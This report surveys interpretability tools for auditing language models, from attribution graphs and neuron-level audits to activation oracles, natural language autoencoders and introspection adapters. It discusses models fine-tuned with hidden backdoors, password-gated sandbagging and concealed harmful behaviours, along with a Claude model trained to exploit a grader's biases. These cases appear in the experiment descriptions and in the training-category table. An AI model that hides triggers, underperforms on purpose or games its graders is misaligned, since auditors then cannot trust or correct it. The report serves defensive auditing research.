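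A graph can also match the output while misrepresenting the mechanism. Ameisen and colleagues compared one feature's influence on another in their graphs with the effect of removing the first feature, and found a rank correlation of 0.72. When they made the same changes in the model and in its replacement, the effects one layer later pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8). The discrepancies grew considerably over further layers, so a graph is better evidence about a short step than about a long chain.

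The method cannot fully explain some behaviours because it holds attention patterns fixed. Given a text that mentions Aunt Sally and later breaks off after "Aunt", a model predicts "Sally". The graph shows that the answer came from the earlier "Sally" but not why the model attended to it, which is the interesting part. In another case, Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capitals. Nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers could not trace where the refusal came from. This gap is worrying for auditors because they need to understand how models handle disguised requests.

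### The costs that return with every model

Ameisen and colleagues describe the effort of training a transcoder as "amortized over its application to circuit discovery". Once trained, a transcoder can be used on any number of prompts, like an SAE's encoder. But its features are fitted to one model's activations, so a new base model generally needs a new transcoder.

For Google's Gemma 2 models, the team estimated that training would take 210 hours on an H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, for the version with 2 billion parameters, and 3,844 hours for the one with 9 billion. The larger model is 4.5 times the size and takes 18 times as long, so training time grows roughly with the square of model size between these two points. The same trend would put a model with 70 billion parameters at around 230,000 hours. Two points are weak evidence for this extrapolation, and part of the increase comes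 from the team's plan to use more features and three times as much text for the larger model.

Memory grows quickly too, because a cross-layer feature needs a separate set of output weights for every layer it writes to. If a model has 18 layers with one feature each, the feature in the first layer needs 18 sets, the one in the second needs 17, and so on, for a total of 171. With 80 layers the total is 3,240, or 19 times as many sets for 4.4 times the layers. The vectors also get longer, which increases memory further.

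Training also requires the target's activations. Llama 3.2 1B has 16 layers and 2,048 numbers per activation. Storing the input and output of every MLP at two bytes per number takes 131 kilobytes per token, or about 131 terabytes for a billion tokens. Lindsey and colleagues report a similar figure of more than 130 terabytes. For Llama 3.3 70B, which has 80 layers and 8,192 numbers per activation, the same calculation gives 2,600 terabytes. Researchers can instead refill a smaller buffer during training. The main reason to store everything is to shuffle the tokens. Ameisen and colleagues got significantly worse results without shuffling, but Lindsey and colleagues found that it made little difference to the final transcoder.

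A new dictionary also needs new labels. Labeling the Haiku transcoder's 30 million features at one minute each would take 500,000 hours, or about 250 years of full-time work. Researchers therefore label only the features that appear in a graph, or let a language model write first drafts of the labels. Ameisen and colleagues generally found human labels more reliable, but people also make mistakes. Working only from examples of text, the team mistook a feature for "6 + 9" for one that represents sums ending in 5. They could correct the label because they could list every two-digit addition. The same check is impossible for a feature about harmful requests, because no one can list them all.

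Analysts have to choose prompts, group features and test the result for each behaviour they study. Tracing a prompt takes more computation when more features are active, so longer prompts take more. Ameisen and colleagues tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed, and they report that understanding a graph takes considerable time and effort. The labour also increases with scale. A larger dictionary captures more of the model, but they found that features became narrower as the dictionary grew, which leaves analysts more of them to group. When Haiku completed 12 prompts with the word "during", no single feature was active on all of them.

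Reading features takes a lot of work even without tracing a circuit. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) reports that short transcripts can produce thousands to millions of SAE feature activations. The researchers therefore trained an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn of a conversation. When a language model had to pick which of ten turns a set of features came from, it succeeded 74% of the time with the averaged features and 95% with the ordinary ones. But it chose the averaged features as the better full description 77% of the time. The averaged features are quicker to read and capture the gist better, but they lose specific details.

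Public tools work only on models far smaller than the largest ones. The library that Hanna and colleagues released handles models with up to 14 billion parameters, and they note that a model's transcoders are often much larger than the model. Anthropic could trace circuits in Haiku because it had the weights, the staff and the computing power. Google DeepMind's interpretability team is also well resourced, but it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) that it had turned from ambitious reverse engineering to problems where it could measure progress more directly.

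### Explanations that fit too easily

In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found brain regions that appeared to respond to the emotions in the pictures. The researchers had tested so many regions that some seemed to respond by chance.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) reports a similar experiment on BERT, an older language model, with its weights set at random so that it had learned nothing. After the network processed 300 sentences from film reviews, some of its activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted this with some success. Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the chance correlations. The classifier's success is harder to correct for, because a random network still passes along information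 about the words it receives. Other studies cited in the paper found plausible SAE features and circuits in random networks.

The obvious safeguard is to run the same method on a copy of the target model with random weights and count only the findings that exceed what the method finds there. For classifiers trained on activations, this eliminated some false discoveries and made the remaining effects substantially smaller. This control is also easier to set up than one in neuroscience, since anyone with the architecture can make a random network.

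But a random control does not help if several different explanations fit the trained network equally well, a problem statisticians call non-identifiability. Suppose a backdoor works through two pathways, A and B, and either is enough to trigger it. A circuit containing only A reproduces the behaviour perfectly, and so does one containing only B, so both pass the faithfulness test. If the analyst disables A to check that it is necessary, B still triggers the backdoor, which makes A look irrelevant. If a company found and removed only A, its model would still have the backdoor.

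Redundancy like this is common in large networks, and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats it as a deeper problem than chance findings. More data of the same kind does not solve it, but a better choice of intervention can. In the example, disabling A and B together would reveal that each was backing up the other. This is hard to scale because the example has only one pair to test, while 1,000 components make almost 500,000 pairs.

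These results weaken the claim that a faithful circuit is the only correct account of a behaviour, but per-model analysis still has its main advantage, which is a causal test on the target itself. For example, an analyst who suspects that certain features make the fine-tune mention basketball when it sees a secret code can suppress them and see whether the references stop, then activate them without the code and see whether the references return. Repeating this with an equal number of randomly chosen features shows whether any disturbance would have had the same effect. An answer from a learned interpreter comes with no such test. An auditor can try to confirm it by prompting the model, but needs the right prompt. The causal test covers only the inputs the analyst ran it on, but it does not depend on the target resembling any other network.

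### Could researchers read the neurons directly?

Researchers do much of the work described above because they believe neurons are too tangled to read. In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that researchers had misread the evidence for this belief. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the older view. One famous neuron in an image model responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detected a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which cites a report in MIT Technology Review.

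In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimated that about 90% of neuron "poles" (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) have one main job. Another 7% or so have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. In 2023, an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The difference is due partly to better tools and newer models, and partly to how "one job" is defined. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on where one sets the threshold and calls the essay a working hypothesis.

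A companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to a few of its many MLP blocks. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of the expert neurons' activations on each pass raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. The researchers also used AI agents to run experiments on neurons and write descriptions of them. Given only a description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire in a passage, though the alternatives were random text. In a harder test, activations simulated from the descriptions repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing a neuron. The agents automate much of the labelling that a new model requires.

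Anthropic's researchers reached a similar conclusion by studying what neurons output rather than what activates them. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron contributes the name "John" for both the password cracker John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, although these inputs have little in common. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Facts still depended on many neurons, and making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many of them.

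If neurons are good enough units, researchers can skip training a dictionary. For Gemma 2 9B, that would save the estimated 3,844 hours and the storage. It would also remove the reconstruction error, because neurons are part of the model rather than an approximation of it. Researchers would still have to choose prompts and test explanations.

Researchers still disagree about whether neurons are good enough. In 2025, Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders did substantially better than strongly active neurons on every measure they compared. But Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, and built a method that traces circuits through them. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment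 Research Center estimates that people currently understand less than 0.01% of top models' inner workings. Even if most neurons have one job, knowing each job would leave much unknown about how millions of them work together.

This is harder in larger models. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to prevent the loss from rising by more than 2.9%. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to 286,000 because the largest model has 36 times as many neurons. For the model in the Goodfire paper, the share is 7.8%, or about 18% counting the expert that processes every token, which the original test left untouched. Explaining a single token completely would therefore still involve a great many neurons. *Datasets Determine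 the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether these results hold for those companies' unpublished architectures.

An auditor with a suspect fine-tuned model may not need a complete explanation, though. Fine-tuning leaves the neurons in place and changes their weights, so the auditor can compare each neuron with its counterpart in the base model and examine those that changed. Shone and Dunlap (2026) did this in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, using models trained to have backdoors and other hidden behaviours. The comparison helped an auditor find the behaviours, and Shone and Dunlap used it to build methods that find them from the weights, without training a dictionary or using labelled examples.

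## How do interpreters that read activations work?

Much of the work in per-model analysis is finding out what an activation represents. Some learned interpreters, such as activation oracles, describe this directly in ordinary English, so nobody has to label features or trace a circuit first. Most of these interpreters start as copies of the target model.

Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) provided the basic method in *LatentQA*. They put an instruction, such as one to act like a pirate, in front of an ordinary message and ran the target model on both. They had GPT write questions and answers about the instruction, then trained a copy of the target to give those answers when it received only a question and the target's activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) lists generalisation as one of the method's difficulties, since a model trained on questions about instructions may not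 be able to answer other kinds.

### Activation oracles

Karvonen and colleagues designed activation oracles to answer any question about an activation, including questions unlike those in training. Suppose an auditor takes three activations from layer 18 of a model as it processes a film review. The oracle's prompt consists of the layer number, three question marks as placeholders, and a question such as "Is this a positive sentiment?" The oracle runs its first two layers as usual. At each placeholder it then computes

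h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖

Here h is the oracle's own activation at the placeholder, v is the activation from the target, and ‖·‖ is the length of a vector. If h has length 10 and v has length 200, the formula shrinks v to length 10 and adds it to h. This puts activations from any layer on the same scale, but the oracle receives only the direction of v, not its length.

Pan and colleagues had replaced h with v instead of adding the two. Karvonen and colleagues tried replacement after the second layer, but the oracle's activations at the placeholders grew 100,000-fold during training, so they switched to addition.

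The training data has about one million examples from three tasks. Of these, 64,000 are Pan and colleagues' questions about system prompts. Another 336,000 are yes-or-no questions made from seven existing classification datasets, for example about whether a statement is true or which tense a sentence is in. The remaining 600,000 are context prediction examples, in which the oracle receives one or more activations from a web page or chat and predicts the text just before or after them. Context prediction needs no labels, so any body of text can supply more examples. It also seems to help with the other questions. In a comparison on Qwen3-8B with 400,000 examples each, a mixture of all three tasks beat a mixture of the first two on most measures, and training on the full million did better still.

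The oracle is a LoRA adapter on the target's weights. During training, the researchers switched the adapter off to compute the target's activations and on to answer the question, so both steps used the same base weights. An auditor can then use the same oracle on a fine-tuned version of that base model. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that if the fine-tune is also a LoRA adapter, the oracle and the target share all their weights except the two adapters.

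Karvonen and colleagues' oracles were never trained on activations from fine-tuned models, yet they could extract some of what fine-tuning had added. In one test, the researchers fine-tuned models on invented biographies, ran them on a prompt containing only a person's name, and asked the oracle for facts such as the person's favourite food. For the open models, the oracles answered about 14% of the questions correctly, compared with about 5% for a copy without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5, the figure was 35%. The low scores may be partly because the fine-tuned models' activations did not hold the facts in a robust form. Those models answered over 80% of open-ended questions about these people but only about 55% of yes-or-no questions, which is close to chance.

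The oracle trained on only one network, so the log loss gives no guarantee about its answers on a fine-tuned model. Those answers are still useful, presumably because a lightly fine-tuned model represents most things the way its base model does.

*When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found that an oracle trained on the fine-tune it interprets can do worse than one trained on the base model. The targets were Qwen3-8B models fine-tuned to play Taboo, a game in which the model gives hints about a secret word without saying it. For one group of these models, an oracle trained on the base model named the word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a fine-tune with a different secret word named it 71% of the time, and those trained on a fine-tune with the same word only 35%. Simple classifiers could still find the word inside the failing oracles, so the information had reached them. The log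 loss may explain the failure, because it rewards an oracle only for using information that helps it choose between answers. A word that lies behind every training example never helps, so the oracle can learn to disregard it. An interpreter's training examples therefore need to vary in whatever it is supposed to report.

An activation oracle is therefore amortized over inputs and, less reliably, over light fine-tunes of the same base model. It is not amortized over architectures. Karvonen and colleagues trained a separate oracle for each of their four models. An oracle also reveals only what someone thinks to ask about. Anthropic contrasts this with SAEs, which could in principle reveal features nobody was looking for.

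### Better training data for oracles

An oracle trained on poor questions can learn to guess. The questions in Pan and colleagues' dataset often ask for details of a complicated prompt, and Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues argue in *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) that the activations often don't contain those details in an accessible form. When the details are missing or inaccessible, the oracle can lower its loss only by learning which answers are common.

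Bauer and colleagues built a replacement from the target model's chains of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 split each chain in two and wrote a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. For example, if the model is about to abandon an approach, its activations may reflect this before the text does.

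They also changed the text used for context prediction, the layers that supply the activations, and the injection strength. To measure the effects, they created AObench, a set of eleven tasks. One task is to name a Taboo model's secret word, and another is to predict the answer a model would give if someone interrupted its reasoning. A third uses identical tokens from different contexts and checks whether the oracle's answers differ, as they should if it is using more than the tokens. On a scale adjusted for chance, Karvonen and colleagues' recipe scored 0.244 and the full new recipe scored 0.435.

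| Change to the original recipe | Gain on AObench |
|---|---|
| New conversational questions | 0.066 |
| Context prediction on the target's own reasoning instead of web text | 0.030 |
| Activations from layer 22 instead of layer 18 | 0.025 |
| Activations from layers 21 to 25 together | 0.05 |
| Twice the injection strength | Small |
| All changes together | 0.191 |

Bauer and colleagues measured the first four gains in separate experiments, so they may not add up to the total. The first two also overlap, because the new questions also come from the target's own reasoning. Using five layers helped most on tasks that compare a fine-tune with its base, which is what an auditor of fine-tunes cares about. The team considers the improvement in capability marginal and the larger benefit to be an oracle that follows instructions and gives specific answers. They also warn that the language models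 grading open-ended answers are noisy.

*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) uses an oracle for Qwen3.6-27B that receives activations from every layer of the target, each added at the corresponding layer of the oracle. The oracle's training data is 37.5% questions about the user, 37.5% context prediction on web text, and 25% prediction of the target's own responses and reasoning.

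### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes an activation without needing a question about it. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two models together. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor receives only those paragraphs and tries to recover the activation. If it succeeds, the text must have preserved much of what the activation contained.

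The reconstructor is a copy of the target, cut off after the layer from which the activation came. Its own activation at that layer is not yet the answer, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) explains, because it results from processing a description rather than the original text. A learned linear map with an added constant converts it into the reconstruction, ĥ. Training minimises the average of

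‖h − ĥ‖²

If h and ĥ both have length 1, this equals 2(1 − cos), where cos is their cosine similarity. An explanation that leads to a similarity of 0.9 therefore has an error of 0.2, and one that leads to 0.8 has an error of 0.4.

The reconstructor can learn from this error by ordinary regression. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement because it samples discrete words, and gradients cannot pass through that sampling step. It generates several explanations for each activation, the reconstructor's error determines the reward for each, and training makes the explanations with above-average rewards more likely.

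Two untrained copies of the target would make little progress, because the verbalizer has never received a mid-layer activation in place of a word and at first writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore start with supervised training on summaries. Claude Opus 4.5 summarizes what a language model might be "thinking about" at the end of a text snippet. The verbalizer learns to produce this summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. At this stage, explanations account for 30–40% of the variance in activations, and reinforcement learning raises this to 60–80%. At 70%, the squared error is 30% of the error from always guessing the average activation.

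Low reconstruction error does not require readable English. In some early runs without the supervised stage, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. Penalizing the verbalizer's KL divergence from the distribution it had after the supervised stage helps keep its writing intelligible.

The reconstructor also lets researchers test an explanation causally, which they can't do with an oracle's answer. Claude Opus 4.6 was given a line of verse ending in "grab it", and the explanation at the end of the line suggested that the model planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit to a mouse throughout the explanation and passed both versions through the reconstructor. They then added the difference between the two activations to the model's own activation. When they added enough of this difference, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often chose "mouse" or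 "house". However, the method worked only about half the time, and some of the verses were odd.

An NLA trains on reconstruction instead of correct labels, so the argument that the best interpreter outputs the posterior does not apply. The reward favours whatever text helps to rebuild the activation, which may not be what an auditor needs. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) found that all their measures improved on Qwen3-8B during the first 100 steps of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the explanations became worse at revealing when a text was written and how the model had solved a mathematics problem.

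An ordinary NLA also covers only one layer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues applied NLAs to a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had learned to exploit the known biases of an automated grader. An NLA for a layer just before the middle of the model produced explanations that mentioned those biases as a known phenomenon. NLAs for a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not the idea that connected them. An auditor who had trained NLAs only for the later layer would have missed that connecting idea, which was the most important finding.

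Bazzani and Mossing addressed this by giving the verbalizer activations from 28 layers, along with a weighted average of activations from earlier positions. In a short final phase, they also rewarded claims that another model judged true. The new version beat the original on most of their tests. But its reconstructor still had to rebuild only layer 24, so training gave little incentive to describe information that exists only elsewhere.

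Explaining every token position in a long transcript is impractical, so the choice of positions matters too. In *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026) trained a simple model to choose positions from the structure of the conversation, such as whether a token belongs to the user's message or the reply. On three of their four datasets, explaining the best 5% of positions retained 95.8% of the success rate from explaining all of them.

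Each NLA is amortized over inputs to one model but also works on some fine-tunes. Torrielli and colleagues applied existing verbalizers, unchanged, to twelve Taboo models. The explanations contained the model's own secret word at 12–25% of positions and another model's word at no more than 2.8%. The text was identical across models, so the difference must have come from the activations.

How well an NLA transfers depends on how much the fine-tuning changed. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina et al., 2026) reports that NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B and two Gemma models reconstructed the activations of lightly fine-tuned versions with little or no loss. For Llama 3.3 70B, the share of variance explained fell by 24 to 39 percentage points on prompts about the Taboo game. The original NLA was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which was trained on a further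 5.5 trillion tokens. An auditor can check for this failure without knowing any of the target's secrets, because measuring reconstruction error requires no labels.

### Predictive concept decoders

An activation oracle's answer comes with no indication of which part of the activation produced it. Huang and colleagues designed their predictive concept decoder to provide one. An encoder first reduces each activation a to a few entries from a learned dictionary:

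a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b)

W_enc scores 32,768 concepts, and b is a learned offset. TopK keeps the 16 highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and W_emb turns the result back into a vector, a′. A decoder, a copy of the target model with a LoRA adapter, receives a′ and a question. The encoder never receives the question, so it has to pick concepts that are useful for many questions.

The encoder and decoder first train together on 48-token passages of web text. The target, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, processes the first 32 tokens, the encoder compresses the target's activations on tokens 17 to 32, and the decoder predicts the last 16 tokens. The researchers then freeze the encoder and train the decoder to answer questions about what the target assumes about its user, such as marital status. In long runs, many concepts stopped being used, nearly a third of them after 72 million tokens. An extra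 loss term that pulls unused concepts towards current activations kept more than 90% in use. Even with this term, the quality of the concepts began to level off beyond about 100 million tokens.

An auditor can look up the concepts behind a surprising answer from the decoder. When Llama refused harmful requests, it usually cited the user's safety, but about half the decoder's answers attributed the refusals to legal liability. A concept for legal and formal contexts was among the most active in 48 of the 50 cases. This shows that the decoder had a basis for its answer, but not that liability caused the refusals. There is better evidence of the cause for Llama's error of treating 9.11 as greater than 9.9. About 30% of the decoder's answers mentioned dates, date concepts were active in more than 90% of cases, and earlier researchers had corrected the error by suppressing neurons related to dates.

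The drawback is that the decoder receives no information about the concepts that TopK discards. On one jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around the model's safeguards), removing the bottleneck more than tripled the rate at which the decoder recognised the harmful request, even though the decoder had never trained on uncompressed activations. Huang and colleagues tested the system on many inputs to a single model. The system's dictionary, like an SAE's, is fitted to that model, so they have shown amortization over inputs but not over fine-tunes or architectures.

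### Backdoors that the text does not trigger

All these interpreters can miss a behaviour that the text doesn't trigger, because the activations may show no sign of it. If a backdoored model and a clean one have identical activations on some text, no interpreter can tell them apart from those activations.

In practice, fine-tuning usually changes activations a little on every text. Blasi Núñez and colleagues measured this change in Taboo models relative to the typical variation between neutral prompts. The median change was 0.09 to 0.18 times that variation on neutral prompts and 0.26 to 0.72 times on prompts about the game. Even the smaller change can be enough to reveal the secret word. They often recovered it by giving an NLA the difference between the fine-tuned and base models' activations at positions before the user's message, which the user's text cannot affect.

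A Taboo model is an easy case, though, because its secret word is relevant to a game it could be asked to play at any time. Even with this kind of model, *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* found the word harder to detect when the model was refusing a request or discussing something else. A backdoor triggered by a rare code may leave a much weaker signal in the activations when the model processes ordinary text.

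Knowing about a backdoor also means knowing what the model would do with a different prompt, and activations may contain little information about this. Bazzani and Mossing gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When the model got the last question wrong, they checked whether it would have answered differently without the mark, and then whether an NLA's explanation revealed this. Neither a better NLA nor training beyond the first 100 steps improved the results. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the explanations may already contain all the relevant information in the activations.

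Even activations that contain a trigger may not be enough. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model cannot put its own trigger into words.

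## How do interpreters that read weights work?

An interpreter that reads weights does not need a prompt that triggers a backdoor. It also comes closest to simulation-based inference over networks, since every training example is a different network. Some of these interpreters receive the weights as numbers. Others are adapters that a researcher attaches to the target model and runs with it.

### From predicting accuracy to recovering programs

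Early interpreters of weights produced a single number or label. As Kabra and colleagues recount, Unterthiner and colleagues showed in 2020 that simple statistics of a network's weights predict its accuracy, explaining at least 98% of the variation in accuracy between networks. In 2024, Huster and colleagues detected backdoors with linear classifiers trained on such statistics. These classifiers needed labelled examples of backdoored networks, and such a score doesn't describe what a backdoor does.

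Training an interpreter to fully describe a network's mechanism requires many networks whose mechanisms are known exactly, and a compiler can supply them. Tracr, which Lindner and colleagues built in 2023, takes a program written in RASP, a language for describing what transformers compute, and produces the weights of a transformer that runs it. The program might count how often each token appears in the input. Researchers have used such pairs of programs and weights to train meta-models, Atkinson's term for models that predict properties of other models, to recover the program from the weights. In terms of simulation-based inference, the program is the setting and the compiler is the simulator. Because the program determines the weights, it is always a correct label for them, unlike the label on a fine-tune.

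Compiled networks look very different from trained ones, though. *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming* (Takehi, Teoh et al., November 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can write the weights of small game-playing networks directly, without training them. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey et al., 2026) found that these networks are in effect compiled programs. Astra's network for Breakout uses only 815 of its 20,486 weights, some of them as large as 1,000. A network trained on the game uses nearly all its weights, and none is larger than 9.

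Goworek and colleagues then asked two general-purpose models, Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, to translate Astra's network into Python. The models could analyse the weights with code but were told not to run the network. Each wrote a program that chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested. Per-model analysis aims for this kind of complete explanation, but it was possible here because each unit had one clear function, whereas ordinary training spreads a computation over many weights.

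### Teaching a model to describe its own change

Goel and colleagues get their known answers from a different source. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning, makes fine-tunes that have learned something chosen in advance, which is easy, and uses them as training data for the hard task of finding out what a fine-tune has learned.

Each training example starts with a topic, such as Harry Potter. A language model answers ordinary questions as a fan of the topic would. The base model is then fine-tuned on these answers, with the topic hidden behind a trigger code, and the result is labeled "Harry Potter". Of the 4,760 fine-tunes made this way, 100 were set aside for testing. Each is a LoRA adapter of rank 1, the lowest possible rank.

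They then train one further adapter, A, of rank 16. At each step, they attach A to a fine-tune with weights θ₀ + τᵢ, ask which topic it was trained on, and adjust A to make the correct answer yᵢ more likely. The loss over n fine-tunes is

L(A) = −(1/n) Σ log p(yᵢ | question; θ₀ + τᵢ + A)

The question, the base weights and A are the same for every fine-tune, so only τᵢ can make the answers differ. To do better than guessing common topics, A must make its answer depend on τᵢ.

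Without the trigger code, the adapter did about as well as a method that asked each model 20 questions, each preceded by the correct code. The adapter also worked on fine-tunes with another kind of trigger, an invisible character at a random place in the message. It scored 4.58 out of 5 on these, compared with 4.76 on the kind of code it had trained on. Although it had trained only on rank-1 changes, it also gave useful answers about models whose weights had all changed.

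In another experiment, Goel and colleagues trained each fine-tune on 100 invented news stories that expanded on a single headline without containing it. An adapter trained on 8,760 of these fine-tunes could supply the missing headline, scoring 4.22 on Qwen3-4B. The topic and headline adapters were each useless for the other's task.

The method failed to find triggers. Goel and colleagues trained new adapters to report the three digits of the trigger code instead of the topic, and tested them on five base models. The adapters got none of 100 codes right on any model. Goel and colleagues compare this to a program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. Reading the program shows that it may print "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so could take impossibly long. Similarly, a model may need to run its trigger detector backwards to name the trigger,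 whereas it only needs to produce some of the behaviour to name the topic.

### Introspection adapters

Shenoy and colleagues kept the same loss but used a larger base model and more varied fine-tunes, so that the adapter would work on behaviours unlike those in its training set. Their 682 fine-tunes fall into eight categories:

| Category | Fine-tunes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quirks | 100 | Mentions tidal pools in any context |
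| Rare quirks | 100 | Occasionally adds a made-up time of day |
| Backdoors | 100 | Adds errors only when asked to fix spelling |
| Harmful role-play | 100 | Plays down fire risks |
| Benign role-play | 100 | Acts as a safety-focused medical expert |
| Heuristic following | 98 | Always chooses the cheapest home |
| Obscured malign | 56 | Builds unhealthy dependence, hidden among harmless quirks |
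| Sandbagging | 28 | Answers mathematics questions correctly only with a password |

The categories differ in the mix of their training examples as well as in content. Each rare-quirk model was trained on 10,000 examples, of which only 6–15% showed the quirk. In the obscured malign category, as few as a quarter of the examples were harmful, and up to half showed one or two harmless distractors.

If the fine-tuning data stated the behaviour outright, an adapter could appear to work just because the fine-tuned model repeated the statement. Shenoy and colleagues therefore removed such statements from the responses. For models with triggers, they added examples in which a similar but wrong trigger produced normal behaviour, and they mixed in ordinary conversations.

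After this supervised training, an adapter still often reports behaviours that the model does not have. The second stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains against such false reports. Shenoy and colleagues use reports on fine-tunes that the adapter has not trained on. They pair a report that a language model scores at least 7 out of 10 for accuracy with one that scores at least 2 points lower. They also pair correct descriptions with descriptions of unrelated behaviours. If y⁺ is the better report and y⁻ the worse one, the standard DPO loss is

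−log σ(β [log p(y⁺)/p₀(y⁺) − log p(y⁻)/p₀(y⁻)])

Here p₀ is the probability a report had before this stage, and p is its current probability. The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β sets how strongly the preference counts. At the start p equals p₀, so the loss is −log 0.5, or 0.69. Suppose β is 0.1, and training raises the log-probability of "I add errors when asked to fix spelling" by 2 and lowers that of "I give bad medical advice" by 3. The bracket is then 5, and the loss falls to 0.47.

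Supervised training uses only correct reports. The preference stage also uses the adapter's own plausible mistakes, which is probably why it helps. On Llama 3.3 70B, this stage raised accuracy on the kinds of behaviour in the training set and on AuditBench. False reports remained common, especially when Shenoy and colleagues applied an adapter to the base model itself.

### Different weights, same function

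Different weights can compute the same function, which is a problem for interpreters that receive weights as numbers but not for introspection adapters. Reordering the neurons in a hidden layer, along with each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights, does not change the network's output. A layer with 16 neurons has about 21 trillion such orderings, and an interpreter that treats them as different networks has to learn the same thing repeatedly. *WeightBench* (2026) mentions two architectures designed to account for this symmetry, Deep Weight-Space Networks and Neural Functional Networks.

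Fine-tunes of one base model mostly avoid the problem because they inherit the base's ordering of neurons. But LoRA adapters have a symmetry of their own. An adapter stores its change to a weight matrix as a product, BA, and infinitely many pairs of matrices have the same product. For example, a column B = (2, 4) and a row A = (3, 1) give the matrix with rows (6, 2) and (12, 4), and so do B = (1, 2) and A = (6, 2). In general, replacing B with BG and A with G⁻¹A, for any invertible matrix G, leaves the product unchanged. An introspection adapter is unaffected because running the model uses only the product.

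Han and colleagues remove this ambiguity before their interpreter, W2T, receives the weights. They use the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes a change ΔW of rank r as a sum of r simple parts:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + … + σᵣuᵣvᵣᵀ

Each part has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ. If the layer's input points along v, the part adds σ times u to the output. In the small example, both pairs give v = (0.95, 0.32), u = (0.45, 0.89) and σ = 14.1. In an SVD, u and v can still change sign together, so Han and colleagues use a convention to fix the signs.

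Computing the SVD of the full matrix would be slow, so Han and colleagues first factor B and Aᵀ separately by QR decomposition, which writes each as a matrix with perpendicular, unit-length columns times a small square matrix. They multiply the first small matrix by the transpose of the second and take the SVD of the result. For a rank-64 change to an 8,192 by 8,192 matrix, this means decomposing only a 64 by 64 matrix. W2T turns each part into a token. One transformer combines the tokens for each weight matrix, and another combines the results across matrices into a summary of the whole adapter.

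The canonical form made a large difference in some tests, but it does not guarantee that an interpreter can recover what an adapter learned. Han and colleagues tested how well interpreters could predict the scores of adapters for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a set of science questions. W2T's predictions correlated with the real scores at 0.99, compared with 0.72 for a simple network that read B and A directly. In another test, interpreters had to name the emotions in the subset of the GoEmotions dataset used to train each adapter. W2T's average F1 score, which penalizes both missed and false labels, was only 5.7 out of 100, compared with 2.9 for the simple network.

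### LoRAcles

*LoRAcles* applies the same decomposition to produce answers in ordinary language. The model card *LoRAcle* describes a version that reads adapters for Qwen3-Coder-30B, a mixture-of-experts model. This version takes seven kinds of weight matrix in each of 48 layers and keeps the 16 strongest directions for each, which makes 5,376 direction tokens. It keeps the input directions for matrices that take their input from the model's main stream of activations and the output directions for matrices that write back to that stream, so every direction has 2,048 numbers, the same as one of the model's activations.

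The interpreter is a copy of the base model with its own adapter. It receives the direction tokens at placeholders in its prompt, using the same formula as activation oracles. That formula discards each token's length, and therefore the strength σ, but the tokens are ordered from strongest to weakest. The interpreter then answers a question about the fine-tune without running it.

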